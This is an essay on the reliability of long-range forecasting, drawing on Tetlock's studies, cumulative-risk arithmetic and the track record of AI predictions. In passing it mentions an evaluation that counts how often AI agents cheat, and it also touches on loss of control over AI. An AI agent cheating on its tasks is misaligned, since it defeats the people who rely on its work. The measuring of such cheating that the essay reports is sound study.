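Extending a trend can produce a date that looks like a forecast but depends on the choice of curve. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen. The rate had risen from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, it might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Adding the same number of bits each year gives roughly 22 letters per minute in 2020, which is far slower than speech, while multiplying by the same factor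 every four years gives about 180,000. The quoted passage does not defend a choice between these two readings of "similar".

Nordmann thought the habit did practical harm because ethical concern is scarce, and people who direct it at incredible futures have less left for current technologies. He contrasted it with the response to global warming. The public and politicians, he said, first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. The contrast is fair but incomplete, because somebody had to take warming seriously as a possibility before anyone would look for the trend.

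Nordmann's paper takes up AI by responding to Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Bostrom concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann accused him of shifting the burden of proof, so that people who declined to prepare for an unknown future had to justify themselves. Nordmann was right that ignorance alone doesn't make two outcomes equally likely. But Bostrom had asked readers only to consider a possibility, not to treat it as a fact. Nordmann called that possibility "incredible", which is also a judgement of likelihood, and he offered little evidence for it.

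The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in the same journal in 2008 that if ethicists avoided everything too speculative, science would go ahead without ethical guidance and some of the most important work in ethics would become impossible. Roache saw the focus on speculation as a distraction and argued that ethicists should put their effort where it does the most good. On this view, both the severity and the likelihood of an outcome matter, so a sufficiently terrible outcome may be worth preparing for even if it is very improbable.

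Roache is right that "speculative" doesn't mean "unimportant". But weighing an outcome by its likelihood, as Roache's rule requires, takes at least a rough probability, and speculators haven't supplied one. Nordmann needs one too, because anyone who ignores a terrible outcome as too remote is assuming, explicitly or not, that its probability is low.

Later writers have mostly looked for a middle way by asking what the speculation is for. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* allows unrealistic cases in basic moral philosophy if someone can show that the principles being tested should hold in such extreme conditions. Such cases are harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can do harm by drawing attention from more urgent matters. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School argues that the more authors have to guess about a technology, the more they should keep to theoretical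 conclusions and avoid practical advice. Armin Grunwald would accept speculation about future technology if its authors make clear what sort of knowledge it is, but he would not call the result applied ethics.

By these standards, Russell's cancer machine is good speculation when he uses it to explain a problem with goals, but it would be bad if someone used it to set a research budget. People can also test part of the story without waiting for superintelligence, much as Gray Swan does when it counts how often agents cheat. Speculation is easier to defend when it leads to such tests than when it leads only to more speculation.

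Nordmann accepted thought experiments such as Descartes' deceiving demon, which philosophers learn from without believing. He also accepted scrutiny of any vision of the future that people use to justify research they are funding now, which matters for AI. Companies now raise and spend large sums to build AGI, so AGI passes his test whether or not it is near. He would want critics to question the promise of AGI and what it requires of people today, and to leave aside what life would be like if AGI were built.

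### A century of five-year reports

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) seems like the kind of project Nordmann had in mind. It grew out of a panel that Horvitz commissioned in 2008, when he was president of the main association of AI researchers. One group on the panel studied near-term issues, another studied more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third studied legal and ethical problems. Afterwards, Horvitz thought the questions were too big for a single study, so he proposed a hundred-year programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014.

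The hundred years in the name of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) refer to how long the study is supposed to run, not how far ahead it is supposed to forecast. Every five years, a standing committee recruits a new panel of experts, which spends about a year assessing AI's development and its effects on society. The panels' mission is to "track and anticipate" the spread of AI, according to AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021). In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from her time as chair of the standing committee, Barbara Grosz explained that the study was set up as a lasting process because AI's effects are hard to anticipate.

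Horvitz's founding memo suggests eighteen topics, most of which were already current issues in 2014, including privacy, liability law, high-speed trading and autonomous weapons. Another is loss of control over AI, which he labelled as speculation but still wanted people to study, because research could either show the feared outcomes to be infeasible or suggest ways of making them less likely. He thought such anxieties should be addressed "even if they are unwarranted". He also expected delays in putting useful AI to work, for example in hospitals, to keep outweighing the worries. His position is close to the sceptics' second premise, that speculation is legitimate, but does not include their fourth, that there is little useful to do yet.

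AI100's design meets some of Muehlhauser's complaints. AI100 describes its panels as returning to the same standing questions every five years, so each new panel can check what earlier ones wrote, and Horvitz's memo includes the question of how well people have predicted AI's progress in the past. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the 2026 panel answered twelve such questions and compared developments with what its predecessors wrote in 2021. But Horvitz asked the panels for assessments and recommendations, not probabilities, so nobody can give them a Brier score. Nearly all of the 2026 panel's twelve main points are about the past five years or the present. The one that clearly looks ahead is that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace holds.

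## How accuracy changes as forecasts reach further ahead

The first sceptical premise, that near-term forecasts are more reliable than long-range ones, holds for most subjects where forecasts have been checked against outcomes. But accuracy falls much faster in some subjects than in others. A forecast of the weather on a particular day next month is almost useless, while specialists who estimated in 1988 and 1997 which countries would acquire nuclear weapons were nearly as accurate over twenty-five years as over five.

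### Why errors grow

Small mistakes about the present can compound. If a weather model's starting temperature is wrong by a tenth of a degree and the error doubles every day, the model will be wrong by almost thirteen degrees after a week. Halving the starting error with better instruments would delay this by only one day. Real weather is more complicated, but its forecasts lose accuracy in much the same way. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) wrote that forecasters lose accuracy by the third or fourth day and do no better than a coin flip beyond a week. They thought science might extend that limit somewhat but would never remove it.

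Differences in assumed growth rates also compound as forecasts reach further ahead. If one person expects computing power to grow by 40% a year and another expects 60%, their forecasts differ by about 14% for next year and by a factor of nearly four for ten years from now.

Geoffrey Hinton compares predicting the future to looking into fog. He told the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz that people can see clearly for a year or two, but "beyond that you have no idea", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*. The comparison suits exponential change because each stretch of fog blocks the same fraction of the light that reaches it. If 100 metres of fog lets through a tenth of the light, 300 metres lets through a thousandth, so a driver who sees well at 100 metres may see nothing at 300. Hinton argues that nobody ten years earlier would have predicted today's AI. That is a fair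 point about AI, but the comparison doesn't establish how far ahead people can forecast, and Hinton himself put the limit at five years in 2016.

Shocks also accumulate. The uprisings across the Middle East in 2011 began with the suicidal protest of a single Tunisian fruit seller. Gardner and Tetlock point out that intelligence analysts had known for years, even decades, that the region was unstable, but could not have known what would set it off. Longer forecasts leave time for more of these events. If a quantity gets a random push every year, and the pushes are unrelated and about equally large, the typical error grows with the square root of time, so it is about five times as large for a twenty-five-year forecast as for a one-year forecast. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, compared the process to shuffling cards, an idea from a lunch conversation with the psychologist Daniel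 Kahneman. He told his audience that it takes about seven shuffles to destroy all the order in a sorted pack, and wondered how long it takes for every reliable signal about the future to disappear.

People make forecasting even harder by trying to predict one another. An Egyptian deciding in 2011 whether to join a protest had to guess how many others would turn up, because a small crowd was dangerous and a large one fairly safe. Everyone else was making the same guess, and rumours could change those guesses within minutes.

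Finally, the question can go out of date. When Tetlock first asked about future nuclear powers in 1988, his list left out Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which were still parts of the Soviet Union. By 1997 they were independent and he added them. India had exploded a bomb in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear power, so the researchers later had to check whether their results depended on when they counted India as one.

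Some subjects avoid most of these problems. *Predicting, forecasting, and superforecasting* (2016) describes population size as one of the simplest things to project because it changes continuously and roughly in a straight line. Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that what forecasters know about the weather goes stale within days, but what they know about the climate stays useful for decades. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Chicago on 9 July next year, but the day will almost certainly be warmer than 9 January.

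### Tetlock's experts and the chimp

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the most famous evidence on how well people predict politics. It reports a project that ran from 1987 to 2003, in which about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions. Tetlock usually asked them to give a probability for each of three possible futures. For example, they judged whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next two or five years, and whether the largest party in parliament would lose that position, keep it or strengthen it after the next election or the next two. Each expert answered questions about two countries inside their speciality and two outside it.

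The questions covered horizons of one to twenty-five years, but few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the twenty-five-year ones had reached their target dates by 2005. The book therefore compares forecasts one or two years ahead with longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. Muehlhauser's review, Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reproduces the scores, which can be converted to percentages using Tetlock's rules of thumb. Most of the non-experts were specialists in other fields.

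| | Calibration (typical gap) | Discrimination (share of variation in outcomes predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

At longer range, the experts' calibration hardly changed, but their discrimination fell by about a fifth, which eliminated their small lead over people from other fields. Tetlock has written that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser agrees that it declined but found a smaller drop than that claim had led him to expect. The forecasts were not very accurate to begin with, so their accuracy could not fall far.

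The average expert in Tetlock's project did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, according to Gardner and Tetlock. Many people know only the cruder summary that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The average combines two groups, which Tetlock called hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs explained everything through one big idea and often called things certain or impossible. They did worse than random guessing on their longer-range forecasts, according to passages from Tetlock's later book in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*. Foxes drew on many sources, often said "however", and did modestly better than random guessing. Neither a doctorate nor access to classified information made a difference to which group an expert belonged to.

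In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock complains about how politicians use the result, calling it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to cite the book as a reason for ignoring experts on the consequences of Brexit. He is partly responsible for the confusion, because in 2015 he told his Edge class that at five years it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance, and that those who managed it still didn't beat simple extrapolation. The fairest reading is that experts had a little foresight about elections, growth rates and policies over a few years. The book could not show that longer forecasts were futile, because it had almost no results for them.

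### Twenty-five years later

Those results arrived in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues returned to the old project's longest-range questions, which thirteen people had answered in 1988 and thirty-four in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of twenty-one candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within five, ten and twenty-five years. The 1997 group also estimated the probability of border changes or secession in forty cases, including the border between Russia and Ukraine and secession in Sudan.

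The researchers chose these subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. They avoided questions that were too hard, such as who would be the American president in twenty-five years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. They chose what they call slow-motion variables, which change in at least 5% but fewer than 25% of cases over twenty-five years. Three countries on the nuclear list later qualified as nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the forty border questions ended in a change.

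*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, compares the groups using the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve shows how often a government would catch real cases, and how often it would raise false alarms, if it acted on the forecasts at each possible threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. If the government had acted whenever a specialist's five-year probability of proliferation reached 30%, it would have caught 82% of the cases that happened and acted needlessly in 4% of those that didn't. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about an event that happened gave a higher probability than a randomly chosen forecast about an event that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

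The measure ignores calibration. In the earlier example, Ana would score 0.5, Ben 0.8, and Cleo a perfect 1 despite her poor calibration.

| | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear proliferation, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border change, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Forecasters scored higher on the hardest nuclear proliferation task than on the easiest border task. Generalists forecasting proliferation twenty-five years ahead scored 0.89, while specialists forecasting borders only five years ahead scored 0.86. Ranking the two tasks by horizon alone would therefore put them in the wrong order of difficulty.

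The proliferation specialists' average Brier score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at twenty-five, but more countries change over the longer period, which by itself tends to raise the score. A rule that gave every country the true average rate of change scored 0.02 at five years and 0.10 at twenty-five. The specialists therefore matched the rule at five years and did much better than it at twenty-five, even though the rule used a rate that nobody could have known in advance. On borders, the forecasters' lead over the same kind of rule shrank slightly, from 0.03 to 0.02.

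The specialists did well mainly because they gave higher probabilities to the countries that did build nuclear weapons. Averaged over both years, they put the chance within twenty-five years at between 71% and 75% for Pakistan, North Korea and India, while the generalists put it at a little over 50% for each. The specialists also gave lower probabilities than the generalists for Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Japan. Their worst mistake was Iran, to which they gave 52%. In 1997 one of them wrote that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away" from a bomb, and it tested one nine years later.

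Expertise helped with forecasts of nuclear proliferation but not of border changes. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (Poast, 2023) suggests that this is because proliferation is so technical that a well-informed outsider will almost certainly miss something important. The political scientist Daniel Treisman proposed that the causes of proliferation are more regular. A country needs the means to build a bomb and leaders who think it worth the sanctions, whereas borders move for all sorts of local reasons. Treisman also gave an example in which long-range forecasting is easier than short-range: the effect of economic development on whether a country becomes a democracy. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known.

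### How much weight the long-range study can bear

Tetlock and his co-authors are unusually critical of their own evidence. They had never made the long-range questions a priority, because few people expected to find any skill at twenty-five years. The samples were tiny, with four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and people classified themselves as specialists by answering one question about their careers or publications. Forecasters had about a minute per country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought the chance was 3% had to round it to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers.

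Tetlock and colleagues concede that the accuracy they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They tested part of this objection by scoring only the three countries that went nuclear, and the specialists still did better. But the high AUC depends on only those three countries, two of which count twice because they were on both lists. If Pakistan's government had acted differently in 1998, the same forecasters might look much less accurate.

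The researchers tested such alternative histories. Counting Iran as a nuclear power slightly increased the specialists' lead, because they had rated that outcome more likely than the generalists had. A wider arms race, in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also got the bomb, reduced the lead but did not eliminate it. In their later commentary, they say that such a chain reaction would make the lead "vanish fast", which is a stronger claim than their calculation supports.

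The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists gave 5% for the next ten years, 11% for twenty-five, 29% for fifty and 40% for a hundred. Generalists gave 13%, 18%, 30% and 42%. Because no such attack had happened by 2022, the specialists have the better scores so far. If one had happened before 2007, their average Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73. Nobody can finish scoring these forecasts until 2097. A good record over the first twenty-five years doesn't help anyone choose between the groups' fifty- and hundred-year forecasts, because those are almost the same.

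Tetlock and colleagues estimated accuracy over longer periods by fitting a curve to the scores they had. Shortly after fifty years on this curve, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50%, while proliferation forecasts still beat that strategy after a hundred. This is a weak test because saying 50% is a terrible way to forecast rare events, and someone who had said 0% for every country on the nuclear list would have beaten it easily. Fitting the curve also means assuming that the next seventy-five years will be as orderly as the last twenty-five.

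### Tournaments and forecasting platforms

Studies of short-range forecasts are much larger. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament with several hundred questions, mostly about world events between a month and a year away. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won using forecasts from thousands of volunteers. The team labelled the best 2% each year superforecasters, and about 70% of them kept the title the following year, so luck can't explain most of their success.

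Accuracy also fell with distance in the tournament, but it differed markedly between groups of forecasters as well. Kokotajlo quotes the finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. A chart that Open Philanthropy reproduces shows that ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did clearly better than chance then, and were about as accurate as they were four months before the close.

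Krakovna attributes to Ng the argument that even superforecasters cannot predict anything five years ahead. The tournament that identified superforecasters asked no five-year questions. Tetlock's discouraging remarks about five-year forecasts came from the older project, which did not select its forecasters for accuracy. If Krakovna's paraphrase is right, Ng probably conflated the two projects.

Forecasting websites now hold years of scored predictions, but these are hard to use for measuring how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon. The pseudonymous writer niplav analysed two sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, and found that forecasts on any one question generally improve as its closing date approaches. Comparing different questions is harder because people choose what to ask. If a site has many ten-year questions with obvious answers and many one-month questions about close elections,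 its longer-range forecasts will look more accurate. niplav also tried to estimate the horizon at which forecasts stop being useful. The estimates ranged from less than a day to more than 10²⁰ years, depending on the type of curve and how the data were grouped, so these data can't support any particular limit. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also studied accuracy across horizons, presented its work as a guide to common mistakes and did not offer a formula for correcting long-range forecasts.

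### Is AI more like bombs or borders?

The evidence supports the first premise as a tendency, but not a general limit of five years. How far ahead people can forecast accurately depends heavily on the subject, so a sceptic who uses the premise against long-range claims about AI has to say what kind of subject AI is.

AI arguably resembles nuclear proliferation. Only a few companies and governments can afford to build the most capable systems, which take specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and billions of dollars. Outsiders can track all three to some extent, and the subject is technical enough that specialists may notice things a newspaper reader would miss. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters of proliferation could use a short checklist, asking which states have the means and which have leaders who think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Someone could write a similar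 list for AI laboratories.

The comparison is imperfect because by 1997 physicists had known how to build an atomic bomb for more than fifty years. The specialists had to predict who would choose to build one, and when. Nobody in 2014 knew what it would take to build AGI, so forecasting it was more like predicting the first bomb in 1920. Like nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, AGI also has no track record from which to estimate a base rate. Tetlock and colleagues think long-range forecasts work best where feedback pulls a system back towards its usual state, as sanctions and alliances do when a country considers building a bomb. Progress in AI may instead accelerate itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion, where each improvement would speed up the next. A small error about the rate of progress would then soon lead to a very large error in the predicted date.

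Calling AI a slow-moving variable also assumes part of the answer. The researchers define such a variable as one that changes in fewer than a quarter of cases over twenty-five years, so anyone who applies the label to AI has already sided with the sceptics on timing. Someone who thinks AGI has more than a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2050 will not accept it.

For AGI itself, the case against the comparison is stronger, but the comparison fits misuse much better. When the danger is that more people will get a model that can help with a biological weapon, the technology already exists, and forecasters have to judge who will obtain it and who would want to use it. The proliferation specialists answered similar questions well.

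## Why "some day" can be a safer claim than a date

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and AI pioneer, predicted in *What do you believe is true even though you cannot prove it* (McCarthy, 2005) that human-level AI "will be achieved", but he gave no date. When people asked him for one, he said between five and five hundred years, according to the computer scientist David McAllester, whom Slate Star Codex quotes.

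That range separates two questions that the first sceptical premise treats as one: whether something will happen by a distant date, and when it will happen. A doctor can be almost certain that a forty-year-old patient will be dead in a hundred years without having any idea of the year. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that leading AI scientists strongly expected machines able to do most human jobs to arrive this century, but thought it very difficult to predict when.

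### How a small yearly chance adds up

If an event has a chance *f* of happening in any one year, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − *f*. The chance of getting through *T* years without it is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *T* times. Cumulative risk, the probability that the event happens at least once in that time, is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

| Yearly chance | Within 5 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
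|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 3% | 14.1% | 53.3% | 78.2% | 95.2% |

The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that a year without the event does not change the risk in the next. Tetlock and colleagues use the 1% case to illustrate the risk of nuclear war over a century, but do not claim that 1% is the right figure.

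If we know that an event has a 3% chance of happening each year, we can be 95% sure that it will happen within a century, but we still can't say much about the date. The middle 80% of the probability runs from about the fourth year to the seventy-sixth. This makes McCarthy's range of five to five hundred years for human-level AI seem less silly. If the yearly chance were exactly 1%, that range would have a 94% chance of being right.

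### The middle distance is the hardest

The Brier score shows which of these claims is safest. A forecaster who knows the true rate will state the probability P. The gap between what the forecaster believes and says is then zero, which leaves an expected score of

P(1 − P)

This is largest, and therefore worst, when P is one half.

| Yearly chance | 5 years | 23 years | 50 years | 100 years | 300 years |
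|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

At 3% a year, the hundred-year claim is safer than the five-year one, the opposite of what the first premise suggests. The hardest horizon to predict is about 23 years, when the event has a 50% chance of having happened. At 1% a year, the hardest horizon is about 69 years, so a century is still close to the worst choice, and a claim must extend 300 years ahead to be as safe as the five-year one. A "some day" claim is safe only if its horizon is much longer than the typical wait.

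A good expected score also doesn't show much knowledge. If an event has a 3% chance of happening each year, anyone who predicts that it will happen within 300 years will almost certainly be right.

The near end of the table is easy for a similar reason, and there the Brier score can hide a serious mistake. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, someone who says it cannot happen in the next five years has an expected score of 0.049, while someone who gives the correct probability of 4.9% expects 0.047. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a logarithmic rule for this kind of question. It scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, so anyone who calls an event impossible gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. That seems the better rule for catastrophes, since the serious error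 is to dismiss one that is coming.

### When the yearly chance is unknown or changing

Nobody knows the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, and putting a best guess into the formula can give badly wrong answers. Suppose someone thinks an event is equally likely to be impossible or to have a 3% chance of happening each year. The average yearly chance is 1.5%, which the formula converts to a 78% chance within a century. The correct figure is 48%, half of the 95.2% that a 3% yearly chance would give. The probability can never pass 50% over any period, so this person can't safely claim that the event will happen some day. If fifty years went by without the event, they should become 82% sure that it was impossible.

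The yearly chance can also change, and for AI it probably does. Brooks expected a malevolent machine to need several hard inventions, each with a long wait. If an invention depends on a single breakthrough with a 0.5% chance each year, the average wait is 200 years, but there is a 22% chance of having it within fifty years and a 39% chance within a hundred. If it needs four breakthroughs in sequence, each with a 2% chance per year once work on it begins, the average wait is still 200 years, but those chances fall to about 2% and 14%. "Centuries away" is therefore much more reassuring if Brooks was right that the inventions are separate. If one method can supply several of them at once, as training on vast amounts of text has partly done, an average wait of two centuries leaves a fair chance of a much earlier arrival.

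Forecasters sometimes expect a danger to peak and then fade. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from a tournament on threats to humanity, including the chance that an engineered germ will kill more than 1% of the world's population. Superforecasters put it at 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. Counting from 2023, that is a yearly chance of between 0.05% and 0.06% throughout, so they treated the danger as nearly constant. Specialists gave 8% by 2050 but only 10.25% by 2100, which means a yearly chance of about 0.3% until mid-century and 0.05% afterwards. They may have expected defences to catch up, or they may have failed to consider how much longer the second period was. We can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

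A claim about "some day" guides few decisions, even when it is right. A laboratory deciding whether to hire safety researchers this year learns almost nothing from hearing that human-level AI will exist eventually. McAllester did conclude from McCarthy's answer that, since nobody can predict the date, it is prudent to start thinking about how to make such machines friendly. But the range from five to five hundred years leaves open how much of the probability lies near the early end. At a constant 1% chance per year, human-level AI has a 22% chance of arriving within the first twenty-five years. If it requires a series of slow breakthroughs, the chance of it arriving that early might be almost zero.

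### Giving five years and a hundred the same answer

People often give an event nearly the same probability over a short period as over a long one. In an extreme case that Karger and colleagues describe, someone judges a war less likely in the next three years than in each single year of the three. This can't be right, because a war in the second year is also a war within the three years.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people asked for a probability often answer an easier question, such as how aggressive a government is. The government seems equally aggressive whether the question covers five years or twenty-five, so their estimates hardly change. Others consider the period but do the wrong arithmetic. If the risk is 1% a year, averaging the yearly chances gives 1% for the whole century, while adding them gives 100%.

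The forecasters in their long-range study did better than this. On nuclear proliferation and border changes, they raised their probabilities by an average of four percentage points when the period went from five years to ten, and by another eight when it went from ten to twenty-five. The cumulative-risk formula matched their answers better than simple addition did. But most of those who gave 10% or more for five years gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than the formula implies. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the forecasters may have been right and the assumption of constant risk wrong, but they doubt this was the case between 1997 and 2022.

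Their forecasts of nuclear war are a good test because they extend to a hundred years. The table compares each group's average answers with what the formula gives if the group's ten-year figure is correct and the risk stays constant.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists' answers | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Formula, starting from 5% | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
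| Generalists' answers | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Formula, starting from 13% | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The specialists' answers are close to the formula at every horizon, while the generalists' fall further below it as the horizon lengthens. Averaging may explain some of that gap. The generalists disagreed widely about the next ten years, and averaging very different yearly chances lowers the long-range figure, as it did for the person torn between 0% and 3%. But the generalists' numbers are also what we would expect if they had started with a general sense of danger and adjusted it too little.

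AI researchers show a related inconsistency. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on surveys that asked some researchers how likely human-level AI was by certain years, and asked others in which year it would reach certain probabilities. The researchers who named years gave timelines 57% shorter, even though both questions should produce the same forecast. Many of the researchers probably had no settled forecast in mind and based their answers on the numbers in the question.

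Tetlock and colleagues propose that future studies ask whether a nuclear weapon will *ever* be used in combat, and then by what date the forecaster would be 25%, 50% or 75% sure that it had happened. Such questions are sensible because they force people to separate "whether" from "when", but they also ask for dates, which is the wording that made AI researchers' timelines shorter.

### What this does to intuitions about AI

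Someone who thinks of AI catastrophe as a "5% sort of risk" might give that figure for the next five years, the next twenty-five and the next hundred. But if the yearly chance stays the same, a 5% risk over five years implies a 64% risk over a century, and a 5% risk over a century implies a risk of about a quarter of 1% over five years. So this person is either greatly underestimating the risk over the century or greatly overestimating it over the next five years, and can't tell which without working out a yearly chance.

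The mistake can make each side misjudge the other. A sceptic who hears "10% this century" may find the claim absurd because they picture something that could easily happen next year, although at a constant rate it amounts to about 0.1% a year. Even if sceptics are right that nothing like this will happen in the next five years, that is weak evidence about the next hundred. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, a sceptic who says it won't happen in a given five-year period has a 95% chance of being right, but the event will still probably happen within the century.

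One bias can make forecasters overrate distant risks rather than underrate them. A question about whether something will happen by 2076 can close early only if it happens, since "no" has to wait for the deadline. Forecasters who value earlier rewards more therefore have a reason to lean towards "yes". For example, suppose the true chance is 40%, a "yes" would come in twenty years and a "no" in fifty, and a forecaster values a score 3% less for each year of waiting. That forecaster's best answer is 62%. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) finds strong evidence of this effect in real forecasts, though the distortion seems to be slight. Half of those forecasts looked less than four months ahead, so the larger effect expected at long range is still a prediction.

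People who seem to disagree about whether AI will end badly may partly disagree about when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. At the end, the typical worried participant gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the typical sceptic gave 0.12%. Their estimates for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. The worried group thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics thought this would happen in 2450.

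The thousand-year question included the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being, as well as extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation, so the longer period alone doesn't explain the agreement. Even so, a sceptic who gives 30% over a thousand years has conceded a good deal about whether such an outcome will happen, and needs reasons for expecting most of the danger to come late. At a constant yearly chance, 30% over a thousand years implies nearly 3% by 2100.

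## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Some leading researchers of the 1960s and 1970s expected human-level machines within twenty years or less, but no such machines arrived. Since 2021, most forecasters have expected AI's test scores to rise far more slowly than they did. Several of the worst errors were in forecasts made only one to five years ahead, which is a problem for the first sceptical premise, that near-term forecasts are more reliable.

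### Optimists who were wrong

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In November 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said he had been misquoted. Simon's prediction had not come true by 1985, and four decades later there is still work that no robot can do reliably, such as helping an old person out of bed.

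Alan Turing's older, longer-range forecast came closer than Simon's. In 1950 he estimated that by 2000 a computer could fool about 30% of its questioners in a short typed conversation. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) begins its history of AI prediction with this estimate. No program could do it in 2000, but ChatGPT and similar systems went "way past the old comparisons" in 2022, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Turing's fifty-year forecast was therefore off by a little over twenty years, while Simon's twenty-year forecast is already off by more than forty. Simon's target was much harder, which mattered more than how far ahead he was looking.

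In March 2016 Geoffrey Hinton declined to forecast more than five years ahead, but even five years proved too far for a forecast he made later that year. He said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so software could match doctors at that task without making the profession obsolete.

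AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades well-known predictions, marks Hinton's forecast as missed. By August 2026 its editors had settled five forecasts and counted one success. The other three misses came from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. This is a poor record, but the editors deliberately log the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Hit-or-miss grading also treats a forecast that comes true a few months late the same as one that never does.

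### Always twenty years away?

People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this claim on 95 predictions from a database of 257 statements about AI. Armstrong first converted each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the stated year if the forecaster gave a year with even odds. Phrases such as "during this century" required judgement because they could mean a range or a deadline.

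Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert, and 21 of those (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Of the 33 non-expert predictions, 13 (39%) did the same. They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of those put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the idea.

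Of the 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, 15 had already failed by 2012. The people who made them had put it about as far in the future as the others did, which led Armstrong and Sotala to suspect that recent forecasters were making the same mistakes. The failures are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because any prediction that comes due before human-level AI exists has to be wrong, whether or not the other 80 are any good.

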